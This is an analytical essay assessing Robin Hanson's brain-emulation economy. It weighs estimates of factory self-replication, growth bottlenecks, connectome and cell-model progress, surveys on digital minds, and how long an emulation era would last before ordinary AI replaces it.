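Roodman notes two other odd implications of Hanson's account. If growth is a sum of exponential modes, the seeds of farming and industry must already have been growing among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago. If jumps keep coming, each much faster than the last, the series runs away to infinity, just as the single curve does.

The two readings differ on whether monthly doubling would last. In Hanson's, the economy reaches that speed soon after the jump and then keeps it. On Roodman's curve, doublings take years, then months, then weeks, and the economy passes through a one-month doubling time without stopping there. To reach that point, the growth rate would have to rise about 230-fold from its recent level. At B = .55, this happens only once output is about 20,000 times its 2019 level.

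### How quickly factories could copy themselves

Hanson's other argument comes from manufacturing. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that his colleague Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, he describes 3D printers that can print about half of their own parts in three days. A printer could copy itself in a week if the other parts took equally long to make, or in five weeks if they took ten times as long. Hanson concludes that present manufacturing could reproduce itself in a few weeks to a few months, and he uses one month for the rest of the book.

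The estimate depends on the half of the parts that the printer can't print, such as motors and circuit boards. These come from factories, which need buildings, specialised machines and electricity. Doubling output means duplicating all of that, along with the mines and power stations that supply it. In the comments under Caplan's post, a reader asked what emulations would be producing twice as much of each month, and Hanson answered that it would mostly be what emulations need to exist, such as computers, energy, cooling and buildings. So the economy can't double faster than chip factories and power plants can.

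Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates how quickly factories could double their buildings and equipment. It assumes that AI can direct robots as well as people direct their own bodies, but that machines are no better than today's. American manufacturers add value each year equal to about half the value of their buildings and equipment. If all of that went into new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. It might double in one year or less if factories ran day and night under better management.

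Forethought's second estimate starts with a humanoid robot that costs about $100,000. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. The robot works three times as many hours and, under good direction, gets twice as much done per hour, so its work is worth $240,000 a year and it pays for itself in five months. But the robot costs $100,000 only if its factory already exists and the cost of the factory can be spread over many years. If the number of robots is doubling, new factories have to be built just as fast, and building quickly costs more. These costs lengthen the estimate to one or two years. Cheap AI labour replacing engineers and managers might shorten it to about one year.

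Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, arrives at the same figure from much more detailed data. His series *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses American tables that record what nearly 400 industries buy from one another, such as the steel used to make machinery and the ore, coal and electricity used to make steel. Binder adds how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly it wears out, and assumes that robots and AI do all the work for free. He calculates how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested all its output. In May 2026 he revised his figures for robots and computing, which moderately lowered the growth rates, but the economy still doubles about once a year.

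That is an upper limit for today's methods, because people would want to consume part of the output. But the methods could change. In the third part of the series, Binder considers dropping everything that exists only for human workers, bringing average plants up to the standard of the best, and building cheaper equipment that doesn't last as long. These changes would speed up growth without new inventions.

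The first doubling would take longer than the later ones, because the automated part of the economy starts from almost nothing. Suppose, as in the second part of the series, that it reinvests everything it makes and that the old economy adds a fixed share of its output each year. If it grows at rate g, receives a share s, and needs k dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, total output has doubled after

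ln(1 + g×k/s) / g years

If k is 3 and s is 5%, an automated sector that could double every year would need more than five years to double the world economy for the first time. Even one that could double every month would need nine months.

For the doubling time to fall from a year to a month, machines would have to become much easier to make. Based on how costs have fallen with experience in other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. With three doublings at each rate, the first three would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and so on. The doubling time would drop below a month after five or six years, when there would be about 4,000 times as many robots. Forethought roughly calculates that the Earth has room for this, but nobody knows whether costs would keep falling for so long.

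Forethought uses animals to estimate a maximum speed. In good conditions, a rat population can double in about six weeks and a fruit fly population in days. These rates show that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but they are weak evidence about industry, because a fly grows from food that already contains most of the chemicals it needs, and no animal makes microchips. In Forethought's 2026 conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings. They describe factories run by robots as one stage and manufacturing with atomic precision, which nobody can do yet, as a later one.

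Energy supply suggests a similar range of doubling times. A large solar installation takes about a year to produce as much energy as was used to make it. An economy that depended on such panels would take at least about eight months to double, even if nothing else used energy. Much thinner panels, built to last one year rather than twenty-five, could in principle produce the energy used to make them within weeks. So physics doesn't seem to rule out monthly doublings, but industry would have to replace nearly all its equipment with designs that nobody has built at scale.

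### Caplan's bottlenecks

In his first post, in June 2016, Caplan writes that he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's annual growth rate, which is a small fraction of the growth Hanson predicts. He argues that even zoning could delay construction, and that the friendliest government still has plenty of rules, especially for a technology that threatens powerful people. Raw materials and good locations would also run short. If emulations were bad at any crucial task, everyone would have to wait for humans to do it.

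Hanson replied that the same argument would have ruled out farming and industry. Obstacles probably did delay both, but people eventually overcame them. He asked whether Caplan really believed that nobody could ever remove today's obstacles, even when doing so might let a city or nation quickly dominate the world.

In the follow-up on Econlib, Caplan answers that a monthly doubling requires overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", because bigger and faster changes run into more of them. He gives emulations perhaps a 1% chance of appearing within a century. If they do appear, he thinks one in a million is a generous probability for monthly doublings. He also predicts that at least 95% of economists who study growth empirically would agree with him.

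Caplan is right that the same delay does more harm in a faster economy. Suppose a power station has to wait six months for a permit. At today's growth rate, the economy is about 2% larger when the permit arrives. If output doubles every year, the economy is 41% larger. If output doubles every month, it is 64 times as large, and the power station is hardly worth building. Hanson's reply shows that people can eventually overcome obstacles, but they had centuries to do so for industry and millennia for farming. For output to double every month, every important supplier would have to eliminate delays of more than a few weeks.

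Caplan's other argument is that almost all fantastic claims are false. That justifies a low starting probability, but one in a million also requires near-certainty that no future technology could build factories in weeks, and nobody can be that sure. Davidson looked at the most thorough survey he could find of economists' growth forecasts up to 2100. On average, they expected output per person to grow by 2.1% a year, and every one of them thought it 90% likely that growth would stay below 5%. But the survey included no information about advanced AI or the long history of acceleration, and no question about what would happen if workers could be copied. The economists also rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10.

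### Which bottlenecks matter most

Davidson, and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research institute Epoch AI, examine many such obstacles to judge whether growth could exceed 30% a year, a rate at which output doubles in about two years and eight months. Davidson finds this plausible by 2100 but far from certain. Erdil and Besiroglu see a roughly even chance that widespread automation will bring it about this century. An obstacle too weak to prevent 30% growth could still prevent monthly doublings, so each one has to be assessed separately for the two rates.

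Scarcer ideas and limited land look fairly weak against 30% growth. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, growth accelerates if

λ/φ + β > 1

λ/φ measures how much better technology gets with more research, and β measures how strongly output responds to things people can build more of, including digital workers. Bloom and his colleagues' estimate of how much harder ideas are getting to find implies that λ/φ is about .32, so any β above .68 is enough for growth to accelerate. To prevent the acceleration, land and other fixed inputs would have to account for nearly a third of production, more than six times the share of income that goes to natural resources today. But their share could rise as everything else became abundant.

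Raw materials also seem manageable at first. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Binder argues that their scarcity isn't a hard barrier. When readers of his series debated whether oil would limit a much larger economy, one pointed out that industry can already make oil from coal or natural gas. But after enough doublings, even abundant resources run short. The world uses about 18 terawatts of power, and solar panels covering all the land on Earth might supply about 6,000. That is eight or nine doublings, so an economy that doubled monthly would need all of that power within nine months, unless it found other sources or learned to produce more with less energy.

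Regulation is harder to dismiss, because governments could certainly keep growth below 30% by restricting AI or the factories it needs. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt they could do so for long, because nearly all governments would have to cooperate while the rewards for not cooperating grew and the technology got cheaper. Binder thinks competition makes such restraint unstable, and he expects output to double roughly every year even with heavy regulation. Ordinary rules would be enough to prevent monthly doublings, since it is normal for a permit to take half a year and this requires no global agreement.

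Price would be a further obstacle at that speed. In another of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, technology stands still and growth comes entirely from building more digital workers and more capital. Growth passes 30% a year if a digital worker costs no more than

s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that people save. If the brain does about 10^15 operations a second, the computing power to match one cost about $15,000 at the hardware prices they used. Saving 20% of output would then be enough, and many countries have saved that much. For a monthly doubling, the growth rate has to be about 28 times higher. With the same saving, the formula requires a digital worker that costs around $130. An emulation might also need far more computing than 10^15 operations a second, because it has to reproduce the workings of a brain as well as match its performance.

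Construction time looks like the strongest obstacle to monthly doublings, although it barely matters for 30% growth. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, delays of a few years in adding digital workers reduce growth only slightly. But Forethought reports that a new factory now takes one or two years to build, or most of a year with a very determined effort. By then, an economy that doubled monthly would be thousands of times larger, so investors would want thousands of times their money back. Copying the engineers wouldn't solve this by itself, because concrete would still have to harden and machines would have to arrive.

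A doubling time of about a year has the best support, because it is based on what existing industries need to reproduce themselves. The first doubling would more likely take several years, as would later ones if governments and shortages slowed growth. Monthly doubling is possible after further progress in manufacturing, perhaps after years of very fast growth. Hanson's scenario needs monthly doubling almost from the start, which only his reading of history supports.

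## How abruptly digital minds would arrive

This growth cannot start until there are digital workers. Emulations might take jobs one at a time over decades, or they might be far cheaper than people from the day they appear. Ordinary AI can earn money at some tasks long before it can do the rest, but a half-finished brain model probably does no useful work. Emulations therefore arrive when the last of the three technologies they need (scans, cell models and computers) is ready, and how abruptly they take over depends on which one is last.

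### Which technology comes last

In one of the three cases Hanson distinguishes, cheap enough computers are the last technology that emulations need. Laboratories would already have scans of people and know how to run them, but each emulation would need a supercomputer. Anyone could watch hardware prices fall and estimate when an emulated lawyer would cost less than a human one, so people would anticipate emulations and many firms would get them at about the same time.

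If brain scanning is the last of the required technologies to be developed, people can see emulations coming by following the progress of scanning projects. But scanning a human brain may be so expensive that only one or two groups ever finish. In that case, the first emulations would be copies of very few people, and very few organisations would own them.

If cell models come last, emulations would arrive as a surprise, because nobody can tell how close the search for a working model is to its end. Laboratories would already have brain scans and the computers to run them on, and would be trying one model after another without success. The team that finds a working model could start making emulated workers while its rivals have none, which might give it a good deal of power. Its lead might be short, though, because the model is only information and could leak.

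If scans or cell models are the last technology needed for emulation, computers keep getting cheaper until those arrive. This creates an overhang, a stock of cheap hardware that emulations can use as soon as they become possible. Suppose the hardware for one emulation costs $64 an hour when computers first become good enough, and the price halves every two years. If computers come last, the first emulations cost that much and compete only with well-paid specialists. The price falls to $32 after two years, $16 after four and $2 after ten, so emulations move into one occupation after another. If scans instead arrive ten years after computers are good enough, the first emulations cost $2 an hour and undercut nearly every worker in a rich country at once.

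Hanson's guess that the switch could take five years doesn't require a large overhang. Even if computers were the last of the needed technologies to arrive, five years of falling prices would bring the cost in this example down to about $11 an hour.

Even at a low price, emulations couldn't replace everybody without enough hardware to run them. Suppose the world's suitable computers could run ten million emulations, equal to about 0.3% of the human workforce. Employers would bid the rent for these machines far above $2 an hour. Emulations would again go to the best-paid jobs first, and the owners of the hardware would keep the difference. The number of emulations would have to double more than eight times to match the human workforce, which would take over eight years if the stock of hardware doubled once a year. An overhang makes the switch start more abruptly, but how quickly it finishes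 depends on how fast factories can make more computers.

Wages might not collapse immediately either. Hanson expects them to fall to near subsistence by the time laboratories have scanned about 1,000 people who compete for jobs and have found about 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. A scan of an excellent lawyer could be copied any number of times, but the copies would not be surgeons. If scans stayed expensive, it could take years to get from the first scan to the thousandth.

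### Mapping the wiring

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report was an early attempt to work out what each of the three technologies would require. Sandberg later built a Monte Carlo model, which draws many random combinations of assumptions and calculates an arrival date for each. This method is sensible because people easily misjudge how three uncertain dates combine. If each technology had an independent, even chance of being ready by 2060, the chance that all three were ready would be one in eight. But the results are only as reliable as the assumptions, and both estimates were made before anyone had mapped the wiring of an adult fly's brain.

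Scanning has improved a great deal since then. Zanichelli and colleagues report that tracing one fly neuron took more than 11 hours of human work in 2018. For the complete map of about 140,000 neurons, published in 2024, software did most of the tracing and people spent about 19 minutes correcting each neuron, which still added up to 33 years of work. A map of the fly's entire nervous system, including its connections with the body, appeared in *Nature* in June 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*.

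Mammal brains are much harder to map. The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, where software has found about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025, people had checked just over 1,700 of the axons, the long fibres that carry signals away from neurons. The next projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, which is only 2% or 3% of a mouse's brain.

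In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated what it would take to map a whole mouse brain. As Asimov Press reports, 20 electron microscopes would have to run for about five years, at a cost of $200–300 million, and correcting the mapping software's mistakes by hand would cost another $7–21 billion. A human brain is about 3,000 times larger, so imaging one in five years with the same equipment would take 60,000 microscopes and $600–900 billion, not including the cost of corrections.

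These costs could fall a long way. Zanichelli and colleagues write that the latest software makes about 90% fewer of the most important errors, so correcting a cubic-millimetre sample now costs about as much as imaging it. An alternative to electron microscopy, called expansion microscopy, swells brain tissue until single synapses are visible under a light microscope. One team imaged about a million cubic micrometres of mouse cortex this way in six and a half hours. At that rate, 75 microscopes could image a whole mouse brain in five years. The method can also show where particular proteins are, which electron microscopes mostly can't.

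### Working out what the cells do

A wiring diagram of a nervous system isn't enough by itself to emulate it. Biologists published one for the roundworm's 300 or so neurons in 1986, but nobody has yet emulated the worm. The OpenWorm project has worked on a simulated worm since 2011. Its worm can crawl, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that signals still go only from the simulated neurons to the body. The simulated worm can't yet learn or follow a chemical trail.

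This is partly because worm neurons also communicate outside their synapses. One team switched on individual neurons and measured how others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. Signals often travelled differently than the wiring diagram would predict.

Results from the fly are more encouraging. Philip Shiu and his colleagues turned the fly's wiring map into a model of more than 127,000 neurons. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total is high enough. They fitted only one number, the strength of a synapse, and used the same value throughout the brain. The model's predictions agreed with 91% of 164 experimental results, mainly about feeding and grooming. For some behaviours, then, the wiring and a crude cell model seem to be nearly enough to predict what experiments find.

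But the model's neurons do nothing until somebody stimulates them, and the model leaves out most effects of the chemicals that adjust whole circuits. Predicting when a fly will extend its mouthparts is far from emulating a lawyer, who would have to stay alert and remember what a client said that morning.

To build better cell models, scientists have to record the activity of neurons. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at the same time, even in the worm. In mice, the most recorded at once is about a million neurons, or somewhat more than 1% of the brain, at two measurements a second, which is too slow to pick out individual signals. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can make out single cells only in the top millimetre or so. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore see no foreseeable way to record a whole mouse brain, let alone a human one. They propose learning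 in small animals how to predict what a cell does from its shape, connections and molecules, and then applying those rules to mammals, though nobody has found such rules yet.

### The fly of March 2026

Eon Systems' claim about the fruit fly dates from early March 2026, when its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross posted a video. According to Carboncopies, a non-profit that works on brain emulation, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, then seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder contrasted Eon's use of real wiring data with earlier projects that relied on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

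Eon later explained that it had combined existing models of the fly's brain and body. The blog post *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* says this explanation strengthened neuroscientists' objections. They had already pointed out that Eon seemed to have no model of the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so it was unclear how the brain model controlled the legs. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and an adviser to Eon, said he had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Hanson, who also advises Eon, reposted Hayworth's comment.

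*The digital sphinx* responds to Eon with a deliberately absurd experiment. It connects a model of a worm's brain to a simulated fly's body and uses reinforcement learning to train the combination until it moves convincingly. Since even a model of the wrong animal's brain can be trained to produce lifelike movement, such movement is poor evidence that a brain model is correct.

The episode also suggests that people might not recognise a real breakthrough. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the field has no standard test for emulations. Until it has one, investors and governments could easily believe a false claim or ignore a true one.

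### What would probably come last

Computers are already almost good enough for a demonstration. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain needs about 10^14 operations a second and one or two terabytes of memory. A single top graphics chip is fast enough, but it has only 288 gigabytes of memory. If human neurons needed as much memory each as mouse neurons, a similar model of a human brain would fill the memory of 4,500 to 9,000 such chips.

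A rich laboratory could afford that, but no employer would pay for it to replace a lawyer. If the price of memory halved every two years, enough memory for a person would cost as much as one of today's chips in about 25 years. More detailed cell models would take longer, while specialised hardware might be ready sooner.

Cell models look furthest from ready. Money can buy more microscopes, but nobody knows which experiments would show how to predict a cell's behaviour. That seems to point to Hanson's most abrupt case, where the last discovery comes as a surprise.

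However, scientists would almost certainly get cell models to work in animals first. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a mouse emulation to trigger massive investment in human ones. Before then, few people would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on scanning a human brain, and they couldn't be sure what to look for. If cell models turned out to need the positions of certain proteins, a scan that hadn't recorded them would be useless. So the human brain scan would probably still come last, after the cell models worked.

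In that case, the mouse emulation would be the surprise, and human emulations would follow some years later, after a very visible project that only a few groups could afford. If hardware prices halve every two years, a ten-year overhang would occur only if cell models and scans took about 35 years. If they took only 15 years, each emulation would still need the equivalent of 25 to 50 of today's chips, and emulations would probably spread job by job. An abrupt switch to emulations is therefore more likely if they arrive late.

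### Takeoffs of digital minds

Digital minds other than brain emulations don't need a brain scan, and they may well arrive before emulations. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) use "takeoff" to mean the growth in digital minds after the first one. They measure it by collective welfare capacity, which is roughly how much all digital minds together could benefit or suffer.

A takeoff can be fast or slow, and it can start early or late. It can also level off at different points, for example when digital minds have as much welfare capacity as ten billion humans or as a hundred billion. Growth can be steady, perhaps because the number of minds rises with the supply of computers, or it can come in jumps, as when a ban ends or a company replaces all its systems with a new kind. It can also be uniform or uneven across different kinds of minds. If several companies build different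 kinds, one population might grow quickly while another hardly grows.

These features affect one another. A later start leaves more time to write laws, but it also means more hardware will be available, so the takeoff may be faster and reach a greater height. A jump gives legislators an obvious moment to act, though they may not be ready for it. Hanson's scenario is a fast takeoff to a great height. It is also fairly uniform, since most of the workers are copies of about 1,000 people.

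### What 67 experts expected

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. The participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts on AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Four said they had no specific expertise.

In their survey, Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and told participants to count only those with at least roughly the welfare capacity of a typical human. Doing work was not part of the definition, so an AI that did every job in the world but felt nothing would not count.

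The median participant thought it 90% likely that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% likely that somebody will create one. The median probability of this happening by 2030 was 20%, rising to 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. The median for 2040 was about 50% among both the digital minds researchers and the AI experts, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and only 15% among the forecasters. Seven forecasters are too few to support a firm conclusion, but they make predictions professionally.

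Participants thought the first digital mind would most likely come from machine learning, although they considered brain simulations the most likely kind of system to be capable of experience in principle. They gave a median probability of 27.5% that digital minds will arrive before AI can match people at almost all economically valuable work. That figure is low partly because of some doubt that digital minds will ever arrive, but most participants still seem to expect AI to reach that level first.

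Caviola and Saad also asked how quickly digital minds would multiply. Participants had to assume that the first one would be a machine-learning system created by 2040.

| Collective welfare capacity equal to that of | Median time after the first digital mind | Average, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 year | 12.9 years |
| 1 million humans | 2 years | 33.2 years |
| 1 billion humans | 5 years | 89.2 years |
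| 1 trillion humans | 10 years | 497.6 years |

Each row is a thousandfold increase over the previous one, or about ten doublings. According to the medians, total capacity would double about every five weeks in the second year and about every six months between the fifth and tenth years. The averages are much higher because a few participants expected growth to take centuries or longer.

Participants gave an overhang as one of the main reasons for fast growth, meaning that there would already be enough computing power to run many digital minds when the first one was created. An overhang arises more easily with machine learning than with emulations, because training a system usually takes far more computing power than running one copy. A company that has just trained the first digital mind could use the same hardware to run many copies of it. ChatGPT was one comparison, since new versions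 become available to hundreds of millions of people as soon as OpenAI releases them.

Another argument started from the assumption that a digital mind needs about 10^15 operations a second, as a human brain does by some estimates, so a trillion of them would need 10^27. The computing power used to train AI systems was growing 4.6-fold a year, and more efficient methods effectively tripled that to nearly 14-fold. At that pace, a thousandfold increase takes less than three years. But the 4.6-fold figure is for training, and the world's total computing power may grow more slowly.

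Participants also listed things that could slow growth, including energy shortages, government limits and a lack of demand. Companies might run the first digital minds only internally until they had watched them for a while. We might also create many digital minds without realising it, then stop once we found out.

The survey has serious limits. Caviola and Saad recruited through digital minds research groups, academic networks and AI policy organisations, and they acknowledge that this probably overrepresents people who find digital minds likely or important. The assumption about 2040 also favours fast growth, because if the first digital mind is that easy to make, making more should be easy too.

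The growth figures also can't be converted into numbers of minds, because one mind that runs very fast or feels very intensely could have the welfare capacity of many humans. Total welfare capacity could therefore grow even if nobody created another mind.

### Estimates of how many there will be

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), a report from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, counts individual systems whether or not they feel anything. Shiller looks for five traits that people can observe from outside: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence. A system doesn't need all five to count.

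Shiller makes one estimate from demand and another from supply. For demand, he estimates how many people would want digital minds for each of several possible uses, such as virtual friends, therapists, robot pets and office workers. His median estimate of demand is 4.8 million digital minds in 2030, 253 million in 2035 and 874 million in 2045. The number doubles every ten or eleven months between 2030 and 2035, then every five or six years until 2045. These estimates are very uncertain. For 2030, the top of his 95% range is 2.3 billion, nearly 500 times the median.

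To estimate supply, he projects AI chip capacity and assumes that a small share of it runs digital minds. With moderate growth in capacity and a share of 0.01%, there would be 44 million digital minds in 2030 and 532 million in 2035. With faster growth and a share of 0.1%, there would be about 500 million in 2030 and nearly 14 billion in 2035. He concludes that hardware is unlikely to be the main limit, and that the number of digital minds will depend more on whether people want machines that resemble persons. Even if the overhang is large, digital minds might therefore use little of it.

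Adoption also takes time. Shiller points out that smartphones took about ten years after the first iPhone to saturate the market, and he doesn't expect AI that can do most work as well as people to spread everywhere at once either.

Most of the digital minds in his median forecast would be virtual friends, personal secretaries and characters in computer games, rather than workers of the kind Hanson describes. He expects a virtual friend to run for about six hours a week. Replacements for office workers add much to the total only in less likely scenarios where the numbers are very high.

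Much AI labour could come from specialised tools that have no personality or lasting goals, and so might not count as digital minds. Employers could replace most of their staff with such tools while digital minds remained fairly rare. Hundreds of millions of people could also have artificial friends and still have jobs.

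## How long emulated workers would last before being superseded

Hanson estimates in two separate ways that the emulation era would last a year or two. First, he counts how many times the economy doubled in each earlier era and assumes that the emulation era will contain about as many doublings. Second, he estimates how much work would remain, once emulations exist, before ordinary AI could do everything they do.

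### Counting the doublings in past eras

The length of an era is the number of times the economy doubles multiplied by the doubling time. In Hanson's fitted growth modes, hunting was the largest part of the economy from about 2 million BC to 4856 BC, long enough for 8.9 doublings of 224,000 years each. Farming then led until AD 2020, long enough for 7.6 doublings of 909 years each. Output grew about 480-fold in the hunting era and 190-fold in the farming era, which Hanson describes as "a factor of a few hundred" for each mode.

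If output doubles every month, 7.6 to 8.9 doublings take eight or nine months. For the era to last a year or two, growth would have to be somewhat slower, with output doubling every six to fourteen weeks. With the doubling times of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks from Hanson's preferred fit, the era would end in ten to twenty weeks. Annual doubling has better support, and at that rate the era would last eight or nine years.

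Two eras are a small sample, and a third era in Hanson's figures doesn't match them. The growth of animal brains went through about 16 doublings before hunting took over. The rule also gives very different answers for the present era. If industry became the largest part of the economy in 2020 and has about eight doublings to go, it will last until about 2070 at Hanson's doubling time of 6.3 years, but until late in the next century at the doubling time of 19 years that people have experienced.

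In *The Age of Em*, Hanson also points out that each era so far has contained a similar total number of people. This is hard to apply to emulations, because most would be copies that work for a few hours and then end.

Counting doublings doesn't explain why an era should end after eight of them. In *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, Hanson looks for a clue in the pair of innovations, one in calculating and one in communicating, that spread around the middle of each past era. Foragers acquired reasoning and language, farmers acquired mathematics and writing, and industrial societies acquired computers and telecommunications. None of these changed the growth rate at the time, but it is hard to imagine the following era without them. A similar pair might appear midway through the emulation era, perhaps four months after it begins. Hanson calls this crude speculation from three data points.

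### Counting the steps left to ordinary AI

The second route is based on what ends the emulation era, which is ordinary AI becoming good enough to replace emulations. In Hanson's account, the economy doubles when people have, on average, doubled their abilities across all industries. If AI research keeps its usual pace relative to other industries, one can therefore measure the remaining distance to human-level AI in economic doublings.

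Hanson estimated that at past rates a typical branch of AI research would need two to four centuries to reach human level. The economy doubles about every fifteen years, so three centuries, the midpoint, contain twenty doublings. If emulations arrive when ordinary AI is halfway there, and the economy then doubles every month, the remaining ten doublings take ten months. The full range of two to four centuries gives about seven to thirteen months.

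Hanson then considers two adjustments. Researchers could inspect emulated brains and try out variations, which might help them build ordinary AI. He doubts that this would even double the speed of progress, because learning from a brain's wiring would be like learning to program from somebody else's tangled code. If progress did become twice as fast, five doublings would remain.

The other adjustment makes the era longer. An emulation economy can grow by copying emulations, without new inventions. If half its growth comes from copying, the economy doubles twice for each step up the ladder, so ten steps take twenty doublings.

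The whole calculation fits in one line:

doublings left = 20 × (1 − f) × c / r

Here f is the fraction of the way that ordinary AI has already come, c is the number of economic doublings per step of innovation, and r is how much faster AI research moves than other research. In Hanson's central case, f is one half and c and r are both 1.

| Case | Doublings | Length if output doubles monthly | Subjective time at 1,000 times human speed | Length if output doubles yearly |
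|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as past eras | 7.6 to 8.9 | 8 or 9 months | 630 to 740 years | 8 or 9 years |
| Ordinary AI halfway | 10 | 10 months | 830 years | 10 years |
| Brain studies double AI progress | 5 | 5 months | 420 years | 5 years |
| Half of growth is copying | 20 | 20 months | 1,700 years | 20 years |

Hanson expects emulations to choose a speed at which a whole career fits inside one doubling, so he rounds up and counts at least one subjective century per doubling. Even five doublings would then give them five subjective centuries to change their culture.

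The result depends most on f, the fraction of the distance ordinary AI has covered when emulations arrive. If f is 90%, only two doublings remain and the era lasts two months, and if f is 100%, no doublings remain.

AI research would probably also outpace the rest of the economy. Construction time is the strongest obstacle to monthly doubling, but it slows software research only by delaying new chips. If construction held the economy to one doubling a year while AI research sped ahead, r would be well above 1. Hanson replies that AI would gain little on other fields if only a modest fraction of them were limited by physical processes. But mining, energy, construction and most manufacturing are limited in this way, and together they make up more than a modest fraction of an economy that mostly produces hardware.

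### A million fast researchers

Some of Hanson's readers think the emulation era would end within hours. Suppose a million emulations of top researchers, each a hundred times as productive as an average researcher, run at a million times human speed. If a thousand average researchers worked on AI before, research effort would increase a hundred billion times, and three centuries of progress would take a tenth of a second.

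Hanson replies first that fast minds cost more in proportion to their speed, so a million minds at a million times human speed cost as much as a trillion at human speed. If emulations had just matched the human workforce of about 3.3 billion, the economy would have to double eight more times to run the million fast minds, even if all emulations did AI research. If only 1% of emulated labour went to AI research, it would have to double fifteen times. By then the ten-month era would already have ended.

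This rules out the figure of a tenth of a second, but it still allows an enormous research effort. When emulations match the human workforce, 1% of their labour equals the work of 33 million researchers, 33,000 times the thousand in the example.

Hanson's next reply is that progress rises much more slowly than the number of researchers. He says the measured relationship looks more like a square root, so four times as many researchers make twice as much progress. This alone would still leave the emulation era only hours long, since the square root of a hundred billion is about 316,000, and three centuries divided by 316,000 is a little over eight hours. Combined with the limit on cost, it would make the era much longer. The square root of 33,000 is about 180, which would compress the remaining 150 years into ten months. If emulations put 10% of their labour into AI research, they would finish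 in about three months.

The factor of a hundred for talent is also too high. Some researchers publish a hundred times as much as others, but Hanson points out that much of the difference is apparent only in hindsight. An employer who copied last decade's most successful researcher and gave the copies new problems would probably get good results, but not results a hundred times better than average.

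A square-root relationship measured on the number of researchers may not apply to their speed. A thousand people working at once will duplicate some of each other's work, but one person who thinks a thousand times faster will not. Fast researchers would still have to wait for experiments. A week-long training run would last 19 subjective years for somebody at 1,000 times human speed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into final training runs. More computers would help only with experiments that can run at the same time.

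Finally, Hanson replies that most innovation doesn't come from formal research. If it did, he argues, countries that spend more on research should grow much faster, and there is little evidence that they do. This argument is fairly weak, since countries can use each other's discoveries. It also applies less to AI than to retail, for example, because a few laboratories do much of the frontier work in AI. However, Cunningham and colleagues mention an argument that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. If so, AI might learn a good deal from ordinary use, which researchers can't speed up just by thinking faster.

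### What more research effort buys

Cunningham and colleagues offer a newer way to test Hanson's square root. They measure the efficiency of AI algorithms by how little computing it takes to train a system of a given ability. By a 2024 estimate, this efficiency triples every year. Research staff and the stock of AI chips have also grown about threefold a year. Because efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort, the return is about 1, which means that in the long run, 1% more research effort makes algorithms about 1% more efficient. The comparable figure for the whole economy is only about a third.

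A return of 1 is compatible with a square root. For example, both would hold if

A′ = k × √R × √A

A is efficiency, A′ is its improvement per year, R is research effort and k is a constant. Progress rises with the square root of effort, and the rate of growth falls as efficiency increases, because the easiest improvements come first.

If research effort suddenly becomes 33,000 times as large and stays there, the formula gives a 10,000-fold improvement in the first year. At the recent pace of threefold improvement a year, that would have taken a little over eight years. The average speed-up over the year is therefore a little over eightfold, much less than 180-fold, because researchers soon use up the easy improvements.

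This still assumes that everything researchers need increases along with them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If researchers count for a third of total effort, and computing doesn't increase, then multiplying researchers by 33,000 raises effort only 32-fold. The first year would then bring roughly a 17-fold improvement, or two and a half years of progress at the recent pace. These figures are rough, especially because nobody knows how well researchers can replace computing. Cunningham and colleagues found only one attempt to measure this, and they report that it was inconclusive.

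Emulated researchers therefore seem unlikely to finish developing ordinary AI within hours. Whether they would finish within a year depends mainly on how much work was left.

### Whether AI research can sustain itself

Ordinary AI could also do the research that improves it. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI then finds better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would keep speeding up by itself, with no growth in human labour or training compute. Their condition is

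r × e × k > 1

Here r is the return to research, e is how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI, and k is how strongly capability responds to better algorithms. Capability is the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which corresponds to a k of 6.5. If r is 1, the condition holds when each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

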